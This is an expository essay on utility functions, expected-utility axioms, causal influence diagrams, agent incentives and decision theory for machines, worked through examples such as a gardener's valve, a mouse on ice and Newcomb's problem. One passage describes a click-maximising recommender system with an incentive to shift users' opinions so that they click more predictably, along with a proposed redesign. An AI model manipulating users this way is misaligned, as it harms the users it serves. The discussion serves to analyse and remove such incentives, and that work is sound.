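# Whether machines have utility functions, and how preference and choice are represented in causal models

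## What does it mean to have a utility function over outcomes?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome (each way things may turn out) so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and gambles with higher average numbers. The idea began with money. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead. He assumed that this satisfaction grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, so each additional coin adds less. Later theorists let each agent have its own utility function over any kind of outcome, and researchers now apply the same mathematics to machines.

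Lara Buchak's *Decision Theory* explains that philosophers use this mathematics in two rather different ways. The normative use concerns how an agent ought to act, and the interpretive use concerns what an agent's actions reveal about its mental states. Whether a machine has a utility function is mostly an interpretive question, and the answer depends on what it takes for anyone to have one.

### From a ranking to numbers

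Take a gardener who waters her beds from a tank. She wants damp soil, and she would rather not spend the tank water. Three outcomes matter to her:

- A: damp soil, tank untouched
- B: damp soil, tank water spent
- C: dry soil

An agent's preference relation is a ranking that shows, for any two options, which one she would rather have or whether she is indifferent between them. She "weakly prefers" A to B if she finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B if she weakly prefers A to B but does not weakly prefer B to A, and she is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other.

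An agent's preferences are complete if she can compare every pair of outcomes. They are transitive if, whenever she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she also weakly prefers A to C. How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat a preference as just a disposition to choose, which makes completeness automatic, since a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may have no judgment about some pairs. The difference matters for machines because we can easily record their choices but not their judgments, if they have any.

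For a finite list of outcomes, a utility function that represents the ranking exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. We can build one by numbering the outcomes from worst to best, such as u(C)=1, u(B)=2, u(A)=3. The function u(C)=−5, u(B)=2, u(A)=1000 works just as well because it gives the same order. Decision theorists call such a function ordinal because only the order of the numbers is meaningful, not their size or the gaps between them.

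Ordinal utilities therefore shouldn't be averaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two gambles, each an even chance between two prizes. The prizes have ordinal utilities 2 and 4 in the first gamble, and 0 and 5 in the second. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble has the higher average. Replacing the 5 with 10 preserves the ordering but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher one. According to another article in the same encyclopedia, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should limit themselves to comparisons of order because they had no accurate procedure for measuring pleasure in units.

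### Lotteries give the numbers a scale

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way past that limit: ask the agent about gambles. A lottery, in this literature, is an option that yields several outcomes with stated probabilities. Offer the gardener a choice between B for certain and a lottery over A and C, and vary the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. Suppose that happens when the lottery gives A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. Set u(A)=1 and u(C)=0. Then

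u(B) = 0.6 × u(A) + 0.4 × u(C) = 0.6.

On a scale from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best, B has a utility of 0.6. If she had required a 95 per cent chance of A before giving up B, u(B) would be 0.95, and she would hardly mind using tank water.

This calculation assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities with their probabilities as weights. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that assumption gives way to conditions on the preferences themselves. In the usual modern form there are four, and they apply to her ranking of lotteries:

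1. Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: her comparisons of lotteries chain, as above.
3. Continuity: if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, some probability p makes her indifferent between Y and a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.
4. Independence: she weakly prefers X to Y exactly when she weakly prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for any Z and any p above zero. What the two lotteries have in common drops out of the comparison.

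The list of four axioms is a later, tidier version of the original assumptions. Schilirò (2017) notes in *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory* that the original book has no assumption corresponding to today's independence axiom.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where

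EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and L gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. Two technical assumptions stand behind it. Every mixture of available lotteries must itself be available, and the agent must treat a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery that it amounts to.

The proof builds u in the same way as the calibration above. Suppose the gardener faces an even chance of B or C. By continuity, she finds some lottery over A and C exactly as good as B, in this case the 60/40 one. By independence, she can replace B with that lottery without making the whole better or worse. The whole then becomes a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of C. Any lottery over her three outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of A and otherwise C, and she prefers a larger chance of A. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, which here is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

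Whether a rational agent must satisfy the four conditions is a separate dispute. Continuity, for instance, looks doubtful if Z is death and X is a gain of ten dollars. Many people say they would refuse any gamble between the two, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The choice of 1 and 0 as endpoints was arbitrary. If we multiply the gardener's utilities by 10 and add 20, A, B and C get 30, 26 and 20, and the 60/40 lottery averages 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, again equal to B. In general, if v(x) = k·u(x) + m with k positive, every lottery's average changes from EU to k·EU + m, so all comparisons stay the same. Squaring the original utilities keeps the order (1, 0.36, 0) but breaks the indifference, because the lottery still averages 0.6 while B falls to 0.36. So the theorem fixes u up to a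 positive rescaling and a shift, and decision theorists call such a function cardinal. Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful, since the step from B to A is two thirds of the step from C to B on every permitted scale.

An agent's preferences do not fix a single utility function. Buchak treats "the utility function" as shorthand for the whole family of rescaled versions, and does not count the zero point as a real fact about the agent. Comparisons of utility between agents fail for the same reason. Two gardeners could rank every lottery the same way even if dry soil is a catastrophe to one and a mild nuisance to the other.

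### Choosing with errors

The theorem describes an agent who never slips. Real choosers do: give someone the same pair twice and the answer may change. A common way to allow for this is a noisy choice rule, in which better options win more often but not always:

P(A over B) = 1/(1+exp(−b(u(A)−u(B)))).

The parameter b measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At b=0, both options are equally likely to be chosen, whatever their utilities. The gardener's utilities for A and B differ by 0.4, so she picks A about 88 per cent of the time at b=5 and about 98 per cent at b=10. As b grows without limit, her choices approach those of the error-free chooser in the theorem.

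A gardener's errors can show how strongly she prefers one option to another. If she never slips, she picks A over B every time and B over C every time, so we learn only the order. At b=5 she picks B over C about 95 per cent of the time and A over B about 88 per cent of the time, so we can infer that the gap in utility between B and C is larger. This inference depends on the assumed curve, which none of the four axioms supplies. Adding a constant to every utility still changes nothing, but doubling every utility has the same effect on her choices as doubling b. The frequencies therefore determine only b multiplied by the gap, and we can't tell from them whether she has a strong preference or rarely makes errors.

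### Two meanings of "have"

If the gardener's choices satisfy all four axioms, the theorem establishes that a utility function represents them. People say "she has a utility function" to mean this, but also to mean that something inside her computes or stores such a function. The theorem does not establish the second claim, which may or may not be true.

Economists have often been content to use utility functions to describe people's choices without claiming that people calculate utilities. In a 1948 paper that Starmer (2004) quotes at length in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". They didn't think it mattered whether anyone actually did the calculations, and judged the hypothesis by how accurately it predicted the class of decisions it dealt with.

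With machines, one of the two claims can easily be true without the other. Suppose the gardener goes on holiday and wires a valve to a rain gauge, so that the valve opens in the morning if the gauge is dry and otherwise stays shut. After a wet night the possible outcomes are A and B, and the device produces A. After a dry night they are B and C, and it produces B. Its behaviour fits u(A)=1, u(B)=0.6, u(C)=0, or any other numbers in the same order, but the device contains only a gauge and a switch and stores no such numbers. Her neighbour's controller opens its valve on the same mornings, but it holds three numbers in memory, works out which outcome each valve setting would produce, and picks the setting whose outcome has the higher number.

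The representation is enough to predict what happens on ordinary mornings, but the mechanism matters when something changes. If the tank runs so low that dry soil becomes less bad than the alternative, the neighbour can lower the number stored for B and the controller will adjust by itself, whereas the gardener has to rewire her valve.

Buchak names the positions philosophers take on human utility. Formalists regard it as a convenient way to represent preferences, with nothing real behind it. Psychological realists hold that it corresponds to something in the mind, such as strength of desire. Philosophers also disagree about whether preferences define the utility function or merely help us discover it. Functionalists combine answers to both questions, holding that utility is psychologically real and at least partly constituted by its role in preferences. We should not expect to settle the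 matter by asking an agent whether it accepts the axioms because, as Starmer points out, accepting a principle does not entail behaving in accordance with it. Inferring behavior from acceptance requires evidence that agents seldom act against the principles they endorse.

### Acts, states and causes

Real choices rarely come with stated odds. Savage's theory of 1954 deals with this by dividing a decision problem into acts, states and outcomes. States are features of the world that the agent does not control and is unsure about. An act is a function from states to outcomes. In Savage's own example, a cook wonders whether to break a sixth egg into an omelet; the act of breaking it leads to a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and to a ruined one if it is rotten. The gardener, deciding in the evening before she knows whether it will rain, faces this table:

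| | Rain overnight | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | B: damp soil, tank water spent | B: damp soil, tank water spent |
| Leave it shut | A: damp soil, tank untouched | C: dry soil |

Opening the valve has expected utility 0.6 whatever the weather. Leaving it shut has an expected utility equal to her probability of rain. If she puts that at 0.3 she should open the valve, and she should leave it shut only once the probability passes 0.6. (Savage also proved that a rich enough set of preferences among acts reveals the agent's probabilities along with her utilities.)

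The outcomes in such a table must include everything the agent cares about, so "damp soil" is not enough for someone who also cares about the tank. The states must also be independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who is deciding whether to quit and treats the length of his life as the state, although smoking shortens it. The gardener would make the same mistake if she headed a column "soil damp by noon". She must therefore know what her acts affect before she can choose the columns.

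A structural causal model makes that knowledge explicit. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and background noise. Three variables are enough to model the valve with the rain gauge: R (1 if it rains overnight), W (1 if the valve opens in the morning) and M (1 if the soil is damp by noon).

R = N, where the noise N is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0

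W = 1 − R

M = 1 if R = 1 or W = 1, and otherwise 0

The equation for W is a policy, a rule for how a decision depends on what the agent observes. An outcome is a pair of values for W and M, and the gardener's utility function ranks those pairs.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(W=0) replaces the equation for W with W=0 and leaves the other two unchanged, as if someone had jammed the valve shut. It still rains with probability 0.3, and the soil is now damp only if it rains, so the probability of damp soil is 0.3. If we instead observe that the policy has shut the valve under the original equations, we can infer that it rained, so the probability of damp soil is 1.

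The gardener can compare policies by changing only the equation for W. Never opening the valve has an expected utility of 0.3, and always opening it has 0.6. Opening it only after rain is the worst policy, with 0.18. Opening it only after a dry night yields A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7, for an expected utility of 0.72. Without the rain gauge, the best she could do is 0.6, so the gauge is worth 0.12 to her.

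## How is a choice among alternatives written into a causal model?

The three equations for the watered beds include the gardener's policy but not her utilities, which we applied to the results afterwards. A causal influence diagram puts the decision, its effects and the utility in one graph. Decision analysts devised influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to maximise an objective.

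### Building the diagram

Each variable becomes a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. For the gardener, we can build the graph in four steps:

1. Draw circles for overnight rain R and damp soil M, with an arrow from R to M.
2. Draw a square for the valve W, with an arrow from W to M because tank water also wets the soil.
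3. Draw an arrow from R to W. An arrow into a decision is an information link: it means that the value of R is available when the decision is made. Without the rain gauge, we would leave this arrow out.
4. Draw a diamond for the utility U, with arrows from M and W, the two things she cares about. The equation U = M − 0.4W gives A, B and C the same utilities as before (1, 0.6 and 0).

No arrows leave U, because a utility variable measures how good the outcome is for the agent, and anything with further effects belongs to the outcome. If the gardener's satisfaction affected how hard she worked the next day, we would draw her satisfaction as a circle and let the diamond depend on it.

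At this stage W has no equation. Everitt and colleagues use the term "structural causal influence model" for a diagram with equations for every variable except the decisions, plus probabilities for the background noise. A policy such as W = 1 − R supplies the missing equation and makes the model an ordinary structural causal model.

For an agent who has observed o, the expected utility of a decision d is

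EU(d | o) = Σₓ P(x | do(D=d), o) × u(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The agent picks the d with the highest total. After a dry night, opening the valve scores 0.6 and leaving it shut scores 0. After a wet night, the scores are 0.6 and 1. Choosing the better act in each case gives the policy that we earlier found to be worth 0.72.

The do() in the formula treats the act as set from outside, which some decision theorists dispute. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a similar formula, in which the agent may also be unsure which causal model is correct. The agent gives a probability to each combination of model and background noise, works out how every variable would turn out if it performed the act, and averages the utilities of the results.

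### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a smaller example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram is a chain, D → X → U.

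| Choice | Chance of cheese if it doesn't slip | Chance of cheese if it slips | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 |

So the mouse should go right. If it could smell which square held the cheese, we would add a chance variable for the location and an information link from that variable to D. The mouse would then always head for the cheese and reach it with probability 0.75, so its sense of smell would be worth 0.05.

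### How a preference can affect a choice

A reader might reasonably object that the arrows run the wrong way. The mouse goes right because it wants the cheese, which suggests an arrow from U to D.

There can't be an arrow from U to D, because U records whether the mouse gets the cheese on this occasion, and that happens only after the mouse has moved. If the mouse chooses to go right, slips and goes hungry, U is 0, but the mouse still chose to go right. The way U depends on X does influence the choice. Cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and usually lies to the right, and this dependence is in place before the mouse moves. The utility function is the equation for U, and people who look for an arrow from U to D have confused that equation with the value it produces.

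To show this influence in a graph, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable. A mechanism variable stands for the rule that determines the ordinary variable's value. Below, mX is the slipperiness of the ice, mU is how utility depends on position (including where the cheese tends to be), and mD is the mouse's decision rule.

```
   +-----------------------+
   v                       |
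   mD <------- mX          mU
   |           |           |
   v           v           v
   D --------> X --------> U
```

The preference affects the choice along the path mU → mD → D. There is no loop, because the equation for U and the value of U are separate variables.

The two arrows into mD mean that the mouse would follow a different rule if the ice or the cheese were different and it had the chance to learn this. Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1. Going right is then worth 0.30 and going left 0.70, so the mouse should switch to left. If instead the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, it should also switch to left, since choosing left is now the best way to end up on the right. If both change, it should go right again.

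If someone changes a mechanism, for example by altering the ice for every trial, the mouse can learn and adapt its rule. It has no opportunity to adapt if someone pushes it into the left-hand square once, which is do(X=left).

The two arrows into mD also differ in kind. The mouse adapts to the ice only because doing so helps it get cheese. If the cheese arrived at random, wherever the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to adapt, and the arrow from mX would disappear. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from mU "terminal" because it doesn't depend on anything further downstream in this way, and they use terminal arrows to identify which variables are utilities. Which variables they identify depends on what the model includes. If we leave out the cheese, the mouse appears to care about its position for its own sake.

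For the gardener's home-made valve, the arrow from utility to decision rule passes through the gardener, since only she can rewire the valve. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about thermostats. They don't count an installed thermostat as an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policy stays fixed unless someone retrains them.

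### Splitting a utility into parts

The gardener's utility, M − 0.4W, is a sum of two parts. We could replace U with two utility nodes, one that depends only on the soil and one that depends only on the tank, and have her maximise the expected total. Additive utilities can be specified with far fewer numbers. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, each of which could need its own utility, but ten numbers are enough if each variable contributes separately.

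Nothing we have seen the gardener choose shows that her utility really is a sum. To test it we need a fourth outcome, in which the soil is dry and the tank water is spent because the hose has burst. The sum gives this outcome a utility of −0.4. Now offer her two lotteries:

- an even chance of A or the burst hose
- an even chance of B or C

Each lottery gives her a 50 per cent chance of damp soil and a 50 per cent chance of losing the water. They differ only in how these outcomes are paired. If her utility is a sum, both lotteries are worth 0.3 and she is indifferent. If she prefers the second lottery because she hates losing water for nothing, her utility is not additive, and we need a node that depends on both variables.

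Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with such cases, also has a weaker condition called utility independence. Suppose the soil can be dry, damp or soaked. Moisture is utility independent of the tank if her ranking of lotteries over moisture is the same whether the tank is full or empty. Her utility then has the form

u(moisture, tank) = f(tank) + g(tank) × h(moisture), with g always positive.

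For instance, an empty tank might halve the importance of moisture, as long as it halves every difference in utility between moisture levels. The utility is additive only if g is constant.

Decision theorists have usually treated these conditions as matters of taste, which an agent can satisfy or violate without being irrational. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that an agent's causal beliefs should often constrain her utilities as well. His opening example is a headache pill. Because you believe the pill relieves headaches, its value to you depends on whether you have one. If you discovered that the pill had no effect, its value should no longer depend on whether you have a headache.

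To make this precise, Vassend defines the value that x adds once y is in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Vassend then reverses a standard principle about probability, the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else except its effects can tell us more about it. In his version for value, once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, the value it adds does not depend on anything except possibly its causes.

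A doctor is deciding whether to give a patient an antibiotic. The drug can relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor that makes a reaction more likely. The risk factor is therefore relevant to how good it is to give the drug. But if we stipulate that the patient's symptoms improve and no reaction occurs, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value the drug adds. And if researchers found that the risk factor doesn't cause reactions, it should become irrelevant altogether.

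Vassend derives the condition from three premises:

- *Child mediation.* Once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, its remoter effects make no difference to the value it adds, because the variable can influence them only through the direct ones.
- *Modularity.* An intervention leaves utilities unchanged in any part of the graph that it doesn't alter.
- *A causal view of acts.* Once we hold the effects of an intervention fixed, its value doesn't depend on anything it does not affect.

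The graph must also include every shared effect of any two variables. For example, orange juice and a medicine might seem to have independent values until we learn that taking them together makes people ill.

If the condition holds, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct effects. In Vassend's illustration, high patient welfare is worth 100, a long hospital stay −10, symptom relief 10 and an adverse reaction −30. Giving the antibiotic adds 5 if it brings relief without a reaction. A treated patient with relief, no reaction, a short stay and high welfare scores 100 + 10 + 5 = 115. If doctors then start giving another drug that prevents reactions, we have to reconsider only the terms for the direct causes of reactions. Each nonzero term can become a utility node, which gives a principled way to draw the diagram.

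How convincing this is depends mostly on the third premise. A collector might value two matching vases far more than twice as much as one. Neither vase affects the other, so the condition requires the value of each to be independent of the other unless they have an effect in common. If she enjoys looking at the pair, her enjoyment is such an effect, and we can add it to the graph. But she may just want the pair to be together, even in a locked cupboard that nobody will open. Adding a variable for "the pair is complete" doesn't help, since the vases make up the pair rather than cause it. Her preference seems harmless and violates none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so I think it is better to read the condition as a sensible default for agents who value things for their effects than as a requirement of rationality. Vassend claims only that it should "often" apply. Even where it applies,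 it concerns what utilities should be like, and a machine's utilities, if it has any, may not be like that.

### Which variables an agent has an incentive to control

A finished diagram can help us work out what an agent might try to influence. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between wanting control of a variable and being able to influence it. A variable has positive "value of control" if the agent could do better by setting it. If the gardener could control the rain, she could have outcome A every day, which would raise her expected utility from 0.72 to 1. But the valve has no effect on the weather, so she can't use her decision to get rain.

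An agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive only if its decision can also affect the variable. To test for one, we keep the agent's best decision but give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision. If this changes the expected utility, the agent has an incentive to control the variable. If the mouse chooses right but is put where it would have ended up had it chosen left, its expected utility falls from 0.70 to 0.30, so it has an incentive to control its position. After a dry night, the gardener's best decision is to open the valve, which gives a utility of 0.6. If she opened it but the soil were as dry as it would have been with the valve shut, the water would be wasted and her utility would be −0.4, so she has an incentive to control the soil. After a wet night she has no such incentive, because the soil is damp whatever she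 does.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for some choice of equations. We can therefore rule the incentive out from the diagram alone if there is no such path, but if there is one, we need the equations to find out whether the incentive exists and how strong it is.

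Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks. This path may give the system an incentive to change the user's opinions, perhaps because users with stronger emotions click more predictably. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The diagram then has no arrow from the user's new opinions to the utility, so the incentive is gone.

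Kenton and colleagues note that this conclusion depends on where the model of the user comes from. Developers would commonly train it on past clicks, which reflect how posts change people's opinions. If people reacted to posts differently, the trained model would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the best policy. The system therefore adapts to how it influences opinions. This dependence is between mechanisms, and the ordinary diagram doesn't show it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust incentives read from an ordinary diagram only when no mechanism except a decision rule depends on another mechanism. I think this is a serious limitation for trained systems, because training often creates such dependences.

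### Intended effects and side effects

Agents also cause things they have no wish to cause. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Did he intend to destroy the car?

Their test is to suppose that the effect was guaranteed to happen anyway and ask whether some other act would then be at least as good for the agent. If so, the effect was part of the agent's reason for acting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the risk and trouble of arson subtract 4, and his regret about the car subtracts 1. Burning the garage is then worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and doing nothing is worth 0.

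- If the insurers were going to pay him anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10. He would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money.
- If the car was going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would be worth −1. He would still start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect, although he foresaw it.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same kind of path through the graph as an instrumental control incentive. Depending on the numbers, though, an agent can have the incentive without the intention. Bob has an incentive to control what happens to the car, since sparing it would raise his utility from 5 to 6, but destroying it isn't part of his reason for setting the fire. If he didn't care about the car, there would be no path from it to his utility, and the graph alone would rule out both the incentive and the intention.

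Some agents have several reasons to act, and removing any one of them would not change what they do. In one of Halpern's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus was going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing each death separately would therefore imply that he intended neither. Halpern instead looks for the smallest set of variables whose outcomes, if all settled in advance, would remove the agent's reason to act. Here the set contains both deaths, so Louis intended to affect both.

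An agent can also intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern therefore counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best one available for the variables the agent meant to affect. Ward and colleagues object that this definition sometimes counts outcomes the agent can't influence as intended. Suppose a recommender does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it has no power to bring about. On Halpern's definition, the system intends the viewing that happens while the user is asleep and not the viewing that its own recommendations produce. Ward and colleagues avoid this by testing particular outcomes in particular circumstances, which excludes any outcome that would have happened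 whatever the agent did.

Even when the utilities and the causal model are fixed, what an agent intends can depend on which alternatives we compare. Halpern describes a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 (utility 5) and impresses his girlfriend (utility 3), though he dislikes the work (utility −1). If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents (utility 2). If that job is the alternative, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way. Halpern lets the modeller choose the alternatives, and suggests including what the agent would do by default or what others expect of him.

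Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on its beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss an old philosophical case in which a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's causal model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, and he has no wish to harm the pedestrian. So he did not intend this death, even though he wanted his uncle dead and killed him. To apply the definition of intention to a machine, we would need to know both its utilities and the causal model it acts on.

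## Should the chosen act be treated as an intervention?

The formula for expected utility contains do(D=d), as if someone had set the act from outside. A machine's act in fact comes from its program, its training and its inputs, and an intervention cuts a variable off from exactly such causes. We could instead condition on the act, treating it as evidence like any other observation:

EU(d | o) = Σₓ P(x | D=d, o) × u(x).

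Agents who intervene follow causal decision theory, and agents who condition follow evidential decision theory.

### When the two calculations agree

The two formulas usually give the same answer. They can differ only if something that causes the act also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the act, and the agent hasn't observed enough to block that route. Whatever makes the mouse go right doesn't move the cheese or change the ice, so going right is worth 0.70 under both formulas.

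The gardener's valve does have such a route, because rain both shuts the valve and wets the soil. That is why damp soil was certain when we saw the valve shut but not when we jammed it. The gardener herself has read the gauge, so the valve's position tells her nothing new about the weather. Suppose the valve occasionally sticks at random. If it sticks shut after a dry night, she will expect dry soil whether she conditions or intervenes. (If it never stuck, her policy would never leave it shut after a dry night, and we can't condition on an event with probability zero.)

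The calculations give different results when something the agent can't observe influences both what it does and what it gets. People seldom face copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, which could put them in this position. But *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that others can copy or inspect a machine's code, so machines may often be in it.

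### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who has been right in 99 per cent of previous cases has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both.

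Let utility be the number of dollars. If you condition on your act, the expected utilities are:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

If you intervene, your act can't change what the predictor did. Let q be your probability that the million is there:

One box: 1,000,000q

Both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000, whatever q is and however accurate the predictor is. Accuracy also makes little difference to the evidential result, since an agent who conditions on its act will take one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

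One-boxers point out that evidential agents almost always get the $1 million and causal agents almost never do. Two-boxers reply that the contents of the boxes were fixed before the choice, and that every one-boxer passed up an extra $1,000.

### Intervening on the rule

MacDermott and colleagues place both theories in a single graph with mechanism variables. D is your decision, P the prediction and U your utility. The mechanism mD is your decision rule, and mP is the rule that produces the prediction. An arrow runs from mD to mP because a good predictor would predict something else if you followed a different rule.

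```
   mD -------> mP
   |           |
   v           v
   D           P
   |           |
   +---> U <---+
```

An evidential agent conditions on its act D. The act is evidence about the agent's rule mD, and therefore about the prediction P and the money. A causal agent uses do(D=d), which removes the arrow from mD to D, so its act carries no information about P.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. MacDermott and colleagues express this as an intervention on the agent's decision rule, mD, whereas an agent following causal decision theory intervenes on the act. Changing the rule changes both the act and the prediction, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

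In a second version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million if she expected you to take only one box when you saw it. Once an evidential agent sees the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about what the boxes contain, so it takes both, as a causal agent does. But such agents seldom see the million, and on average they win 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. If they could commit in advance to leaving the thousand whenever they saw the million, they would average 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. A functional agent gets the same average without committing in advance, because it picks the best rule without first conditioning on what it sees.

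A causal agent could also pick a whole rule in this way, but it would still differ from a functional agent in a prisoner's dilemma against a program with identical source code. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The causal agent treats changing its rule as a physical change to one copy of the code. The other copy stays the same, so the causal agent does best by defecting. The functional agent treats changing the rule as changing what the code does everywhere, so it cooperates.

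| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| Causal, choosing a rule | One box | One box | Defects |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperates |

The functional agent's results depend on knowing what would happen if a piece of code gave a different output everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues concede that there is no known way, even in principle, to find this out by experiment. By contrast, we can estimate an evidential agent's probabilities by watching similar agents, and a causal agent's by randomly assigning acts to such agents, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignment.

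### Does a decision count as an intervention?

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the dispute is misplaced, because both camps can average utilities using conditional probabilities and differ only about which event to condition on. One-boxers condition on your taking one box, while two-boxers condition on an action that brings this about, which we can draw as an extra cause of D with no causes of its own. The causal Markov condition for probabilities implies that such an action is independent of anything D doesn't affect, including the prediction. On this account, you should take both boxes if you see yourself as intervening, and one if you don't. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that Meek and Glymour take no stand on how agents should see themselves.

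Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extended Meek and Glymour's analysis to "exotic" choices involving crystal balls and time travellers. His broader proposal, as Stern describes it in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, is to use causal models to make explicit what we assume about a problem's causal structure and which question we are asking. This is good advice for Newcomb's problem, where "what should I do?" could be a question about an act or about a rule.

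Exotic choices also expose a gap in Meek and Glymour's argument. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern imagines an oracle telling a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birthweight, and so can a more dangerous genetic condition. If she takes up smoking, she has another explanation for the low weight, so she should think the genetic condition less likely. This holds even if her decision is an intervention, and even though smoking can't change the baby's genes.

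Applying the idea to Newcomb's problem raises a more basic difficulty. If the predictor is right about 99 per cent of people like you, you have little reason to think your choice is independent of her prediction. Stern describes how a two-boxer can respond that only interventions are genuine choices, and that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, you should choose as if you were intervening, even though you are nearly certain that you aren't.

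This response fits machines badly. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz (2017) considers an agent whose disposition completely determines its choice, and a predictor who errs only because she has imperfect access to that disposition. This model contains no possible intervention on the choice. Yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program them. Schwarz also imagines random electrical noise in the agent's muscles that sometimes makes it take one box. The noise is an intervention in the technical sense, but it isn't something the agent does.

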